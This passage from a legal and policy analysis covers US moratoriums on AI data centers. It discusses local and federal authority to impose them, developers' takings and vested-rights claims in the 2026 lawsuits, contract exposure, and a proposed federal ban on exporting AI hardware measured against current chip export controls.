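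Where a moratorium is allowed, it must usually be temporary and serve a planning purpose, such as giving officials time to study data centers and write new zoning rules. The local government can adopt it as interim zoning, which requires public notice, a hearing and often a review by the planning commission. It can instead use its general police power, which is quicker but riskier, because a court may decide the measure is really zoning and void it for skipping those steps. In some states, the way the government adopts the moratorium also matters. A South Carolina court struck down a moratorium on building permits because the city council had adopted it by a simple motion, while Georgia's Supreme Court has held that a temporary moratorium does not need a formal ordinance.

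Many local measures look vulnerable on these points. Of the 348 moratorium texts Bommarito analyzed, 59 percent do not define the use they restrict, 77 percent contain no exemptions, and only about one in five includes the detailed findings that courts expect. These figures cover every type of project in the survey, so they may not describe data center moratoriums exactly.

The median moratorium lasts 365 days, but some are much shorter or longer. Ypsilanti, Michigan, adopted one for 60 days, while the pause in Harvey County, Kansas, runs from January 2026 to the end of 2028. DeKalb County, Georgia, began with 100 days in mid-2025 and has extended the pause several times. Courts grow suspicious when a government renews a moratorium without doing the study it promised. A long pause also strengthens a developer's claim for compensation. Developers have begun to challenge some counties' authority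 in court. Permanent bans such as Monterey Park's are not subject to these time limits but must satisfy the rules for lasting zoning changes.

A state can take back the authority it has given local governments. West Virginia's 2025 law bars counties and cities from limiting certified data center projects "in any way" and exempts those projects from local zoning, noise rules and building inspections. The state building code still applies. In some states, energy commissions also influence where data centers go by deciding where large users may connect to the grid, according to The Regulatory Review's *Jockeying for Control of AI Data Centers* (2026).

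Other states may hesitate to copy West Virginia. Reason's *Federalism will save the data centers* (2026) notes that states have overridden local limits on housing, but doubts that they will do the same for something as unpopular as data centers. The November results support that doubt, because legislators would be overriding bans that local voters had just approved, in some places by large margins.

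### The dormant Commerce Clause

The dormant Commerce Clause also limits state and local bans. Courts have inferred this doctrine from Congress's constitutional power over interstate commerce. It bars states from discriminating against that commerce or burdening it excessively, even when Congress has passed no law on the subject. Mondaq's *State Regulation of Data Centers*, a summary of an analysis by the law firm WilmerHale, lists the doctrine among the likely grounds for challenging state data center laws.

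A law that favors local businesses over those from other states is nearly always invalid, so Georgia almost certainly could not admit data centers owned by Georgia companies and refuse all others. An ordinary moratorium treats all developers alike, so a challenger would have to show that the burden on interstate commerce clearly exceeds the local benefits. That is hard to do, and the Supreme Court made it harder in 2023 when it rejected a challenge to California's rules on pork from other states.

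The Washington Examiner opinion article *States shouldn't reap AI benefits without bearing costs* argues that states may not enjoy the benefits of a national project while refusing its costs, and cites a case in which the Supreme Court struck down Iowa's restrictions on large trucks. But Iowa was obstructing trucks on their way to other states. A state that refuses new data centers does not stop data from crossing its territory, and its residents' use of AI services hosted elsewhere is interstate commerce. The comparison would be stronger if so many states imposed bans that companies had nowhere left to build.

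The Commerce Clause's limits on state bans do not apply to Congress, because they derive from Congress's own power to regulate interstate commerce. Congress could pass a national ban that burdened interstate commerce as heavily as it chose. It could also authorize state restrictions that courts would otherwise strike down.

### Federal attempts to override state and local limits

The Constitution makes valid federal law superior to state and local law. Displacing a lower government's rule is called preemption. Congress could preempt every state and local constraint on data centers, or only those that add to or differ from a federal standard. It could also set minimum requirements and let states go beyond them, as the Clean Air Act does.

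In 2025, a House Republican budget bill would have blocked state and local AI laws for ten years. The National Conference of State Legislatures warned that the provision would undercut states' authority over the permitting, construction and operation of data centers, according to the Center for American Progress Action, a liberal advocacy group. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

In a July 2025 executive order, President Trump told federal agencies to speed up their own permits for data centers and directed the Secretary of Commerce to arrange financial support for qualifying projects. The AI Now Institute's *Reassert Congressional Authority over White House AI Executive Order Overreach* argues that Congress could limit such support through its control of federal spending.

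A second order, from December 2025, targets state AI laws. It creates a Justice Department task force to sue states and threatens to withhold some federal funds from those whose laws the administration considers burdensome. It also directs officials to draft a bill for Congress that would preempt state AI laws. The draft is supposed to exempt states' rules on data center infrastructure, but not general permitting reforms. It is also unclear whether a county's pause on constructing one type of building counts as an AI law.

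An executive order cannot cancel a state law or a zoning rule by itself. The Supreme Court held in 1952, when it ruled against President Truman's seizure of steel mills, that a president's orders must rest on an act of Congress or on the Constitution. Within existing laws, a president can speed up federal permits, offer federal land, bring lawsuits and set priorities for grants. States could sue if the administration withheld money on conditions that Congress had not authorized. Under the same limit, a president who opposed data centers could slow down federal permits but could not forbid private construction nationwide without a statute.

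The permitting act that Trump signed in December 2026 is a statute, so it has more legal force than either order. But a developer who gets a federal permit faster may still need a local one.

Preemption could also matter to supporters of a national ban. The AI Now Institute's *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* recommends that any moratorium law with federal rules for data centers expressly preserve state and local authority. Otherwise, after Congress set national conditions and lifted the ban, developers could argue that those conditions override stricter local ones. The federal moratorium bill would give communities some protection, because construction could not resume until Congress had ensured their power to reject a project.

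## What developers can claim when a project is stopped

A developer whose project is stopped by a government ban can sue for permission to build, money, or both. To get permission, it must show that the ban is invalid or does not cover its project. It can seek money without disputing that the ban is lawful, by arguing that the government must pay for its loss. Claims for money would matter more against a national ban, because Congress has much firmer authority to stop construction than most counties.

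### Regulatory takings

The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation, and the Fourteenth Amendment extends this rule to states and local governments. The rule plainly applies when a state seizes land for a road. It also covers regulatory takings, which are restrictions so severe that the government must pay even though the owner keeps the property.

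If a restriction removes all economically beneficial use of land, the government must pay the owner unless older rules of property or nuisance law already prohibited the planned use. The Supreme Court set this rule in *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992). David Lucas had paid $975,000 for two beachfront lots, and a later state law stopped him from building houses on them. The trial court found that the lots had become worthless. The rule is narrow, and the Court acknowledged that an owner who lost 95 percent of a property's value might get nothing under it.

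For smaller losses, courts use the test from *Penn Central v. New York City* (1978), a dispute over the city's refusal to allow an office tower above Grand Central Terminal. They weigh three factors:

- how much the restriction costs the owner
- how far it upsets reasonable expectations on which the owner invested
- the character of the government's action, since a general rule for the public good is easier to defend than a physical invasion of someone's land

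The Court found no taking because the owner could keep running the terminal at a reasonable profit. Owners seldom win under this test. In 2001 the Court of Federal Claims, which hears large takings claims against the United States, said it had generally found takings only where property lost well over 85 percent of its value.

*Tahoe-Sierra* (2002) applied these rules to moratoriums. A regional agency had stopped most building around Lake Tahoe for 32 months while it wrote a land-use plan, and landowners argued that they had lost all use of their property for that time. The Supreme Court refused to apply the *Lucas* rule because the land would regain its value when the moratorium ended. Courts must judge each temporary moratorium on its facts, using the *Penn Central* factors. The Court added that a moratorium of more than a year may deserve special skepticism. Vorys' *As Governments Move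 to Pause Data Center Development*, a law firm's briefing, says takings claims are stronger where a government keeps extending a pause, applies it selectively, or uses it as a disguised ban.

A simple calculation shows why short pauses rarely lead to compensation. Suppose that land earns nothing during a ban, regains its full value afterward, and that investors discount future value by 10 percent a year. Then:

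share of value lost = 1 − 1 ÷ 1.1^(years of delay)

A one-year pause costs the owner about 9 percent of the land's value and a three-year pause about 25 percent. The loss reaches 85 percent only after 20 years. Real projects can lose value faster, because permits expire and customers go elsewhere.

### A ban with no end date

Courts would have to decide whether to treat the federal moratorium as temporary, like the one at Lake Tahoe, or as permanent. Government lawyers would point out that Congress could repeal it at any time. Landowners would reply that Congress might never do so, and could cite the long-lived state bans on nuclear plants. Their argument would grow stronger each year the moratorium stayed in force. Even after repeal, the government would have to pay for any period in which the moratorium had amounted to a taking, under a 1987 Supreme Court ruling.

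Bare land would usually keep some value because its owner could still farm it, build warehouses, or put up a data center that falls outside the bill's definition. The *Lucas* rule would therefore rarely apply, even if the ban proved permanent. Under *Penn Central*, a company that had paid a high price for land in the hope of building an AI campus would have to show that its hope was reasonable. That would be harder if it bought the land after Sanders introduced the bill in March 2026.

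The owner of a half-built campus would have a much better claim, because it has spent heavily in reliance on its permits and its building is designed for one purpose. It might recover some of its money by finishing the site as an air-cooled storage center, but the liquid cooling and much of the electrical equipment would go unused. Courts measure the loss against the whole property, so finished buildings already earning rent on the same campus would weaken the claim. A company that had to leave a completed building empty would have nearly as strong a claim.

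An owner barred from upgrading a working site would probably lose a takings claim. Like the owner of Grand Central, it could continue its existing business, and a ban on new sites might let it charge more. Its chips would lose value as they aged, with or without a ban. A claim over chips in storage would also be weak, because the Court said in *Lucas* that owners of movable goods should be aware that new regulation might make those goods worthless.

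### Vested rights, due process and equal protection

A vested right is a developer's right to finish a project under the rules in force when the government approved it. State law determines when the right arises. In Washington State, a complete permit application can be enough, while New York generally requires a valid permit plus substantial construction and spending. Data center developers often spend heavily on land, engineering and grid studies before they apply for any permit, so in many states they have little protection during that period.

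Officials sometimes apply the earlier rules to pending applications without a lawsuit. Bethlehem, Pennsylvania, tightened its data center zoning in October 2026. On November 12, the city's planning commission voted 5–0 to approve a project whose developers had applied before the change, Giella reported. The commission's chairman said its job was to judge the application under the old ordinance.

Vested rights give little protection against Congress, because they come mostly from state law, which a federal ban would override.

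Due process claims are also weaker against Congress. The Constitution requires fair procedure before the government deprives someone of property, so a city that revokes one company's permit without a hearing may act unlawfully. But general laws don't require individual hearings. The Supreme Court held in 1915 that Denver property owners had no right to one on a tax increase that affected all of them, because their protection lay in their power over the lawmakers. Due process also forbids wholly arbitrary laws, but an economic law usually survives if it has a rational link to a legitimate purpose. In 1976 the Court even let Congress make coal companies pay benefits to miners who had left the industry before the law passed. The moratorium would be less retroactive, since it would stop future work without penalizing past work.

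Equal protection requires the government to have a reason for treating similar people differently. A developer can use it to challenge a local rule aimed at a single project. The federal bill would treat all AI data centers alike, and Congress would need only a plausible reason for stopping them but not other heavy users of electricity. The concerns about AI safety and jobs in the bill would probably be enough.

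### The lawsuits of 2026

The best-known takings suit ended without a ruling. On May 12, 2026, commissioners in Hill County, Texas, voted 3–2 for a moratorium of up to a year on data centers outside city limits. RCM Hill's *Plaintiff's Original Complaint* (2026) describes its plan for a 1,235 MW campus there. The company had spent nearly $1 million over 16 months and had contracts to buy more than 800 acres for over $80 million. It estimated its damages at more than $100 million.

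The moratorium could block the project's grid connection. ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, requires large projects to attest that they have all discretionary local approvals or do not need any. RCM Hill had a letter from Hill County confirming that the county had no zoning and required no building permits. Because the moratorium created a new approval requirement, the company said it could no longer make the attestation and would lose its place in ERCOT's current round of grid studies, which would delay the project by a year or more. The company also said that talks with possible tenants had stopped and investors had lost interest in funding a $61.75 million grid deposit.

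A weakness in RCM Hill's takings claim was that, by the company's own figures, the ban had not removed all of the land's value. The company had agreed to pay about $100,000 an acre for farmland that the county appraised at $7,100, a loss of about 93 percent. It argued that its property was the contracts, which had become worth less than nothing. That argument would have had to overcome a 1923 Supreme Court decision that denied compensation to a company with a contract to buy steel. The government had requisitioned the mill's output, and the Court held that this had frustrated the buyer's contract without taking it.

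RCM Hill's argument that the county lacked authority was much stronger. Before voting for the moratorium, the county's chief elected official, Shane Brassell, said "it's illegal," and the county attorney advised that commissioners probably could not adopt one. In 2023, the Texas attorney general's office had concluded that another county had no power to pause solar projects. On June 4, eight days after RCM Hill sued, the commissioners unanimously replaced the moratorium with a checklist of requirements for developers, according to Goldenstein (2026), in *Texas county rescinds data center moratorium after lawsuit*. Brassell still considered the moratorium a success because some developers had left the county in the meantime. The case was then dismissed, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI data center developers begin suing local jurisdictions behind bans and moratoriums*. Whether the county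 has authority to impose the checklist is also an open question, according to the law firm K&L Gates' briefing *Facing a Federal Lawsuit, Hill County Repeals Blanket Pause* (2026).

The Trenton, Ohio, suit is a stronger test of vested rights because Prologis already had its approvals. The city changed its zoning in 2025 to allow data centers in an industrial district, and on December 16 it issued a zoning certificate for the company's 250 MW project. Prologis sued in federal court on November 12, 2026, nine days after voters set the 25 MW limit. It said it had invested more than $42 million. Its position has support in a 1960 Ohio Supreme Court decision, which held that a city could not refuse a building permit under zoning rules it adopted after the owner applied.

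Opponents could argue that Prologis made some of its investment after it knew a ban was possible. A resident appealed the site plan's approval in April 2026, but the appeal failed in June. On September 1, Ohio's Supreme Court ordered the city council to put the ban on the ballot (Court News Ohio, *Trenton Must Place Data-Center-Ban Amendment on Special Election Ballot*, 2026). Construction was still under way after the company sued (Knobel, *Prologis sues Trenton over voter-approved data center restrictions*, 2026).

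The city has said it will defend the lawsuit, but some residents doubt its commitment. On November 19 they asked to join the case, arguing that Trenton and Prologis "actually share a common goal" (Nissley, 2026, *Trenton residents intervene to protect voter-approved data center ban after developer's challenge*). No ruling had been reported by early December.

In Cave City, Kentucky, a dispute over a cemetery may decide a developer's lawsuit before the court considers the city's moratorium. Kentucky Industrial Alliance wants to build a $4.8 billion, 1.2 GW AI campus near the entrance to Mammoth Cave National Park, according to Techstrong.it's *AI developer sues Kentucky town that tried to stop data center project*. The city adopted a one-year moratorium in May 2026. The company sued in June, asking the court to judge its plan under the rules in force when it submitted the plan. The city replied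 that the company had never submitted a valid development plan, according to Glasgow News 1's *Cave City moves to toss lawsuit over data center moratorium* (2026). If the city is right, the company may have no application that qualifies for the earlier rules.

The company's other suit challenges the city's 2024 annexation of the land. The company argues that the owners of a small cemetery on the site never consented, which would void the whole annexation and leave the city with no authority over the project. On August 24 the judge and lawyers agreed to combine the suits and deal with the annexation first (Brown, 2026, *Industrial Alliance lawsuits against Cave City consolidated*). They scheduled a routine hearing for November 23, and no decision had been reported by early December. The Kentucky League of Cities is helping to pay for the city's defense because it wants cities to keep the power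 to pause unforeseen land uses (Kentucky League of Cities, 2026).

Developers have had more success getting governments to repeal moratoriums or settle than winning rulings. *Fast-Tracked but Not Frictionless* (2026), a survey by the law firm Arnold & Porter, found in mid-August that no court had ruled on the merits of a developer's challenge to a data center moratorium, although some governments had withdrawn their moratoriums. Courts have since ruled against developers at early stages of two cases. In one, a Missouri developer failed in November to get an injunction against Greene County's moratorium (Drew, 2026, *Injunction denied in Springfield data center moratorium case*).

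In the other case, the developer DC BLOX sued Nashville over a data center it had proposed near the zoo. It argued that the city had singled it out by putting its application on hold while still processing another company's (Axios' *DC Blox sues over Metro's data center moratorium* (2026)). It also said its project had vested rights. In October a federal judge dismissed most of the suit, according to Akers's *Federal Judge Dismisses DC BLOX Lawsuit Against Metro*. Law360's *Tenn. Judge Tosses Developer's Data Centers Moratorium Suit*, apparently about the same ruling, reports that the judge found the developer inconsistent about what kind of property interest it had. The dismissal was without prejudice, so the developer can refile.

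Some developers can now get their claims heard sooner. Courts normally reject a land-use claim until the government has reached a final position, which lets officials delay a case by not deciding. In a separate Nashville dispute, the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit ruled that a landowner could sue because the city had refused to process its building permit normally, according to the State Bar of Michigan's *e-Journal Summary*. The court's decisions also bind federal judges in Ohio and Kentucky.

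### Arizona's Proposition 207 and investment treaties

Arizona gives landowners much more protection than the U.S. Constitution does. Under Proposition 207, which voters approved in 2006, a state or local government must compensate an owner when a new land-use law reduces the owner's existing rights and lowers the property's market value. The measure sets no minimum loss, so a restriction that cut a site's value by 20 percent could qualify, even though a constitutional takings claim over the same loss would almost certainly fail. The Arizona Republic's *Arizona law could be a costly hurdle for data center crackdown* describes the measure as an obstacle to data center limits.

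Arizona's Proposition 207 has exceptions, including one for rules that protect public health and safety. A government can also avoid payment by exempting the owner from the new rule. A developer that still needed a rezoning might have no existing right to lose. Proposition 207 would not help against a national ban, because an Arizona statute cannot make the federal government pay.

Foreign investors may have claims under investment treaties, which the United States has with about 40 countries. Many of these treaties let an investor seek compensation before an international tribunal if the host government expropriates its investment or treats it unfairly. K&L Gates advises investors to arrange their ownership to qualify for treaty protection before a dispute is foreseeable, because doing so afterward is difficult. The US government is the defendant in these cases even when a state or city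 imposed the restriction.

Tribunals have been reluctant to make governments pay for general regulation. Methanex, a Canadian company, sought about $970 million after California banned a gasoline additive, and lost in 2005. The tribunal held that a nondiscriminatory rule for a public purpose is not normally an expropriation unless the government had specifically promised the investor not to regulate. A data center company would therefore need more than an ordinary permit to win such a claim. The United States also has no treaty that would let investors from Japan or the United Arab Emirates bring one, though they have put large sums into American AI projects.

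### Leases, power, chips and loans

A ban would also lead to disputes between companies over who bears the loss. A force majeure clause excuses a party while an event outside its control prevents it from performing. Courts in New York, whose law governs many large commercial contracts, read these clauses narrowly and generally excuse a party only for the kinds of event the clause names. They usually do not excuse a party from paying money it owes. A change-of-law clause sets out who pays when a new law makes performance illegal or more expensive, and may let the parties change the price or end the contract.

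| Contract | What the ban would prevent | Likely result under common terms |
|---|---|---|
| Lease of an unfinished data center | Finishing the building | A later delivery date, then the tenant's right to cancel |
| Long-term power purchase | Using the power at the new site | The developer keeps paying and tries to resell the power |
| Chip order | Installing the chips at the new site | The buyer still has to accept and pay for them |
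| Construction loan | Finishing by the agreed date | The lender stops advancing money, but the existing debt remains |

A developer could lose its tenant while still owing money for power, chips and interest. A hyperscaler could move chips to finished sites, but only where installing them did not count as an upgrade. A smaller company with one project would have fewer options, and its lender might take over a building that nobody could finish.

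If a contract lacks a suitable clause, a court may still excuse performance that a new law has made impossible or pointless. Courts are less willing to do this when the parties could have foreseen the problem, and anyone who signed a contract after March 2026 could have known about the moratorium bill. K&L Gates' *Machines Fight Back* (2026) recommends adapting force majeure and material adverse change clauses to this risk. Material adverse change clauses let a lender or buyer withdraw if a project's prospects worsen sharply. The briefing also recommends stating who owns any claim against the government. Otherwise a landlord, tenant and lender might all claim the same compensation.

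Companies usually could not recover these contract losses from the federal government. The 1923 steel decision is a precedent against such claims, and the Constitution's ban on laws that impair contracts applies only to states.

### Which claims could cost the Treasury money

Takings claims for half-built campuses and finished but empty buildings are the largest risk. Owners would file them in the Court of Federal Claims, normally within six years, and the Treasury would pay any awards with interest. Compensation is based on the market value the owners lost, which could be much more or less than they had spent.

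Even these claims would be uncertain. A 2006 federal law required the removal of a private terminal's gates at Dallas's Love Field airport. The Court of Federal Claims awarded the terminal's leaseholders $133.5 million, but an appeals court reversed the award in 2018, partly because the terminal had not been profitable under the earlier restrictions. A data center with a signed tenant could prove its expected income more easily.

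The government could also owe money for breaking its own contracts. Oil companies paid $156 million for leases off North Carolina, and in 1990 Congress passed a law that delayed their exploration. In 2000, the Supreme Court ordered the government to return the money. A company that had paid to lease federal land for an AI data center could make a similar claim. The government would reply that the oil law was aimed at particular leases, while a national moratorium would apply to everyone, and courts often excuse the government when a general law prevents it from keeping a contract.

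Owners of undeveloped land, and of operating sites that the ban kept from upgrading, would probably receive no compensation, at least in the ban's early years. Claims based on vested rights, due process or equal protection would probably fail against a ban passed by Congress. Treaty claims are possible but would require unusual facts, such as a specific federal promise to the investor.

Congress could greatly reduce the cost by exempting projects already under construction, as New York's legislature did in its own bill.

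## The proposed ban on exporting AI hardware

Section 4 of the federal moratorium bill would ban exports of AI hardware to keep computing capacity from moving abroad. Under the bill's text (U.S. Congress), the Secretary of Commerce "shall prohibit" sending computing hardware to AI data centers in any country without laws comparable to those the bill requires of the United States. Noor named China as one such country in *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters*, but in practice the ban would probably cover every country.

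### What section 4 prohibits

Section 4 takes its definitions of export, reexport and in-country transfer from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main US law on exports of commercial goods that also have military uses. An export sends an item out of the United States. A reexport sends it from one foreign country to another, and an in-country transfer changes its use or user within a single foreign country. The ban would therefore still apply after the first sale. A German company that had bought American chips for weather forecasting could not later sell them to a German AI company.

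The hardware includes semiconductors, integrated circuits and all "products containing integrated circuits," such as computers, networking equipment and data storage systems, regardless of performance. Read literally, the definition covers an air conditioner with a control chip, but a court would probably limit it to computing equipment because all the listed examples are of that kind.

The ban covers hardware that the buyer will use in an AI data center or otherwise use to train or deploy AI models at scale. Phones, cars and game consoles could still be exported, and so could the machines that make chips, because they are used in factories. The section does not mention software or finished AI models.

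Two drafting problems make the ban's reach uncertain. Section 3 defines "artificial intelligence data center" only for "this section," so the term is undefined in section 4. A court would probably apply section 3's definition, but an exporter could not be sure. Section 4 also does not require the data center to be in the country receiving the hardware, so it would cover some shipments that the sponsors are very unlikely to have intended to ban. For example, TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, has sent chips from its Arizona factory to Taiwan for packaging, the step that joins processors to memory. If those chips were meant for an AI data center in Texas, shipping them to Taiwan would still be an export, for a prohibited use, to a country without comparable laws.

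### Which countries have comparable laws

The United States would fail the test when the bill took effect. It has no law requiring the government to approve AI products before release, and no law that shares AI companies' wealth with the public. The Commerce Department would therefore have to compare foreign laws with a description of American laws that did not yet exist.

No other country appears to have all of these laws either. China comes closest to the approval requirement, because companies there must pass a security assessment and register before offering generative AI to the public. However, the assessment deals largely with political content. The European Union's AI Act makes developers of the most powerful models assess and reduce serious risks, but does not require a regulator's approval before release. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, also relies mainly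 on duties for companies. None of these laws guarantees workers a share of the gains from AI or prohibits subsidies for data centers.

The bill doesn't define "comparable," so one Commerce Secretary might accept a country with strict AI safety rules and strong unions, while another could insist on every item, including the power of local communities to reject a data center. The bill also doesn't set a deadline for decisions or create a way for countries to apply. A president who opposed the ban could weaken it considerably by accepting the laws of many countries as comparable. It is unclear whether anyone could challenge such a decision in court. The Export Control Reform Act exempts most of Commerce's export decisions from judicial review, but section 4 would not be part of that act.

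The bill's wealth-sharing condition could also conflict with other US policies. A foreign government might meet the condition by taxing American AI companies, but the United States has threatened tariffs on countries that tax its technology companies' digital services.

The test concerns a country's laws on AI, workers and data centers, so a country that copied only the American moratorium on construction would not qualify for chips. The first country to pass comparable laws could import American chips and build data centers with them while construction in the United States was still illegal.

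Section 4 has no end date and would not automatically end with the domestic ban. If Congress passed all the required laws and ended the moratorium, American companies could build at home again, but exports to each country would remain illegal until that country changed its own laws. Repealing section 3 alone would also leave the export ban in place, and courts would then have to decide whether "comparable" still referred to the conditions in the repealed section.

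### Current controls on AI chips

US export rules already restrict AI chips, mainly to keep them from China. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sets the limits by a measure called total processing performance:

total processing performance = trillions of operations per second × length of each operation in bits

Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip introduced in 2022, performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a score of about 15,800. A data center chip that scores 4,800 or more falls under the strictest controls. Some less powerful chips also do if they pack enough performance into a small area.

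A company needs a license to send controlled chips to several dozen countries that the United States regards as security or weapons risks, including China, Russia, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule in force since November 19, extended this requirement to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand because buyers there might divert chips elsewhere. Companies headquartered in the United States can still send chips to their own sites in those five countries without a license if the exporter reports the shipments. The rule also restricts large-scale remote use of chips by Chinese companies.

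Since 2023, exporters have also needed a license to sell controlled chips to a company with its headquarters or parent company in China, wherever the chips are going. Quartz (2026) reported this when BIS restated the requirement in May.

BIS loosened the rules for China itself in January 2026. It had presumed that it would refuse licenses for high-end AI chips, but it now decides case by case for chips that score below 21,000 and meet a limit on memory speed, according to the text of the rule and a briefing by the law firm Morgan Lewis, *BIS revises export review policy for advanced AI chips* (2026). Nvidia's H200 qualifies, but its newer B200, with a score of about 36,000, does not. The exporter must certify that US customers have enough supply, limit shipments to China and Macau to 50 percent, and have an independent American laboratory test the chips, according to Finnegan, another law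 firm. These licenses have produced little business so far. In both August and November, Nvidia left Chinese data center chips out of its revenue forecast.

The nearest precedent for a worldwide restriction is the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025. It would have required licenses for advanced chips almost everywhere, with exceptions for close allies and quotas for most other countries. The government never enforced it, and BIS formally rescinded it in the November rule.

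| | Current rules | Section 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Chips above set performance levels, and products containing them | All semiconductors and computing equipment |
| Destinations | Listed countries, and Chinese companies anywhere | Every country without comparable laws |
| Uses | Nearly all | AI data centers and AI at scale |
| Licenses | Possible | None |
| How a country regains access | The US government changes its rules | The country changes its laws |

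Section 4 would close the licensing route to China and end the exemption for American companies' sites in Malaysia and the other four countries. The largest change would be for US allies. Germany and Japan can buy advanced chips freely today because the US government trusts them not to pass the chips on, but under the bill their access would depend on their laws on employment, electricity bills and union labor.

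Other chip export bills of 2025 and 2026 are much narrower. The GAIN AI Act would have made chipmakers offer advanced chips to American buyers before selling them to China and other countries of concern. The Senate put it in its annual defense bill in October 2025, but negotiators dropped it in December. The Chip Security Act would require exported chips to report their location, and the SAFE CHIPS Act would stop the administration from loosening its rules on China for 30 months. The AI OVERWATCH Act would let Congress block individual sales to China, as it can with arms sales, and a House committee approved it by 42 votes to 2 in January 2026. None of these bills would restrict sales to an ally because of its domestic laws, and the GAIN AI Act was based on the assumption that American companies would keep building data centers.

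### Chips that never enter the United States

Nvidia designs its chips in California, but TSMC makes most of them in Taiwan, and Taiwanese companies assemble many of the servers. A finished server can go from Taiwan to Europe without passing through the United States. An export ban limited to goods leaving American territory would miss much of the trade.

US law applies export controls to some goods made abroad through foreign direct product rules. Holland & Knight (2024), a law firm, explains that such a rule has two parts. The first describes the product, which must come directly from specified American technology or software, or from a factory whose plant or major equipment comes directly from such technology or software. The second describes the destination, use or user. An advanced AI chip from TSMC usually satisfies the first part, because its designers use American software and its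 factory uses American machines. In January 2025, the AI Diffusion Rule extended the destination part to the whole world for these chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the November rule kept this worldwide scope but rescinded most of the AI Diffusion Rule.

US export rules apply worldwide, but they do not require a license for every shipment. An Nvidia chip going from Taiwan to Norway, for example, is subject to the rules but can currently be shipped without a license. Congress or BIS could therefore prohibit such shipments without first extending US jurisdiction to the chip.

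The bill does not mention the foreign direct product rule. The best argument that the rule applies is that the bill borrows its definitions from the Export Control Reform Act. In that act, "reexport" refers to items subject to the act's controls, which already cover advanced chips from Taiwan. Sending such a chip on to Norway would therefore be a reexport. An exporter could reply that courts presume federal laws do not apply abroad unless Congress clearly says so. That reply is fairly weak because reexports and in-country transfers take place abroad by definition.

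The ban would probably cover advanced AI chips from Taiwan, but its coverage of other hardware is much less clear. The existing rule for AI chips applies only above certain performance levels. A Taiwanese network switch or an ordinary South Korean memory chip could count as "computing infrastructure hardware" under the bill and still fall outside American control. To stop such sales, BIS would have to write a broader rule, as it did for Russia in 2022.

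### An American data center in Norway

Suppose an American cloud company is building a 25 MW AI data center in Norway, with room for 12,500 chips. The company has installed half of them. Another 3,000 are in a Texas warehouse, and the remaining 3,250 are at a server factory in Taiwan.

Under the rules of December 2026, the company does not need a license based on destination, because Norway is not on any of the lists. It would need a license if it knew that the site would sell large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies.

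The bill would stop the Texas shipment immediately. The company's ownership of the site would not exempt the shipment, because sending an item abroad is an export even when the owner stays the same. The bill has no grace period, even for a cargo plane in the air on the day of enactment, whereas the November rule allows 30 days for some shipments already on their way. The chips in Taiwan would also have to stay there if the foreign direct product rule applied.

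The 6,250 installed chips could keep running, since section 4 does not prohibit their use, but the company could not send replacements for chips that failed. If 5 percent failed each year, the Norwegian site would have about 4,800 left after five years. The bill would likely be less harsh on an existing site in the United States, where ordinary repairs are probably legal. Selling the chips to another AI company in Norway would be a prohibited in-country transfer. The company could bring them back to the United States, but the domestic moratorium would leave few places to install them.

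Norway could restore the supply only by changing its laws. It has strong unions, and its municipalities have considerable control over land use. Its sovereign wealth fund, which invests the country's oil revenue for the public, owns shares in the largest American technology companies. The Commerce Department might accept the fund as a form of wealth sharing, but Norway would still need a system for approving AI products before release.

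### What chipmakers could lose

Chipmakers do not report how much of their hardware goes into AI data centers abroad, so any estimate of their exposure is rough. In the fiscal year that ended in January 2026, Nvidia had revenue of $215.9 billion, according to figures from its annual report on edgar.tools' *Segment Information*:

| Customer's headquarters | Revenue (billions) | Share |
|---|---|---|
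| United States | $149.6 | 69% |
| Taiwan | $42.3 | 20% |
| China, including Hong Kong | $19.7 | 9% |
| Other | $4.3 | 2% |

Customers outside the United States accounted for 31 percent of revenue, or 22 percent excluding China. Neither figure measures foreign use, because the chips may end up outside the country where the customer is headquartered. Many of the Taiwanese customers assemble servers for American companies, which inflates the foreign share, while American cloud companies lower it by putting chips in their data centers in Europe and Asia.

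Nvidia's data center revenue was $107.6 billion in the three months to October 25, 2026. If 20 to 30 percent of that hardware went abroad, the export ban would put roughly $85 billion to $130 billion of annual sales at risk at that pace, though the true figure could fall outside that range. Makers of memory and networking chips, such as Micron and Broadcom, would lose sales too.

Nvidia could not make up for lost exports by selling more at home, because the domestic moratorium would stop its American customers from filling new buildings at the same time. It would still have to meet its commitments to suppliers, which had reached $390 billion by October, up from $279 billion a quarter earlier, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). After a much smaller restriction in 2025, when the government began to require licenses for a single chip designed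 for China, Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and purchase commitments.

### Other suppliers

Foreign buyers cut off from American chips would look for other sources, most obviously China's Huawei. Its main limit has been production. In June 2025, the head of BIS told Congress that Huawei would make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, nearly all of them for Chinese customers. That many chips would fill 16 sites the size of the Norwegian one. Huawei has since planned large increases, but Chinese customers would compete with foreign buyers for the extra chips.

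Buyers of Huawei's Ascend chips would also take on a legal risk, because BIS warned in May 2025 that the chips had probably involved violations of US export rules and that companies using them could face penalties. A government that had just lost access to American chips might have less reason to respect that warning. The ban would also give Chinese manufacturers a large group of customers outside China with no better option, which they now lack. It would probably help them little in the first year or two, but considerably more if it lasted a decade.

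Taiwan and South Korea could do more than China to undermine the ban, at least at first. Taiwan's TSMC makes the processors, and South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung make most of the high-speed memory that AI chips need. Together they could supply chips designed by companies outside the United States. But their factories depend on American machines and software, which Washington could threaten to withhold.

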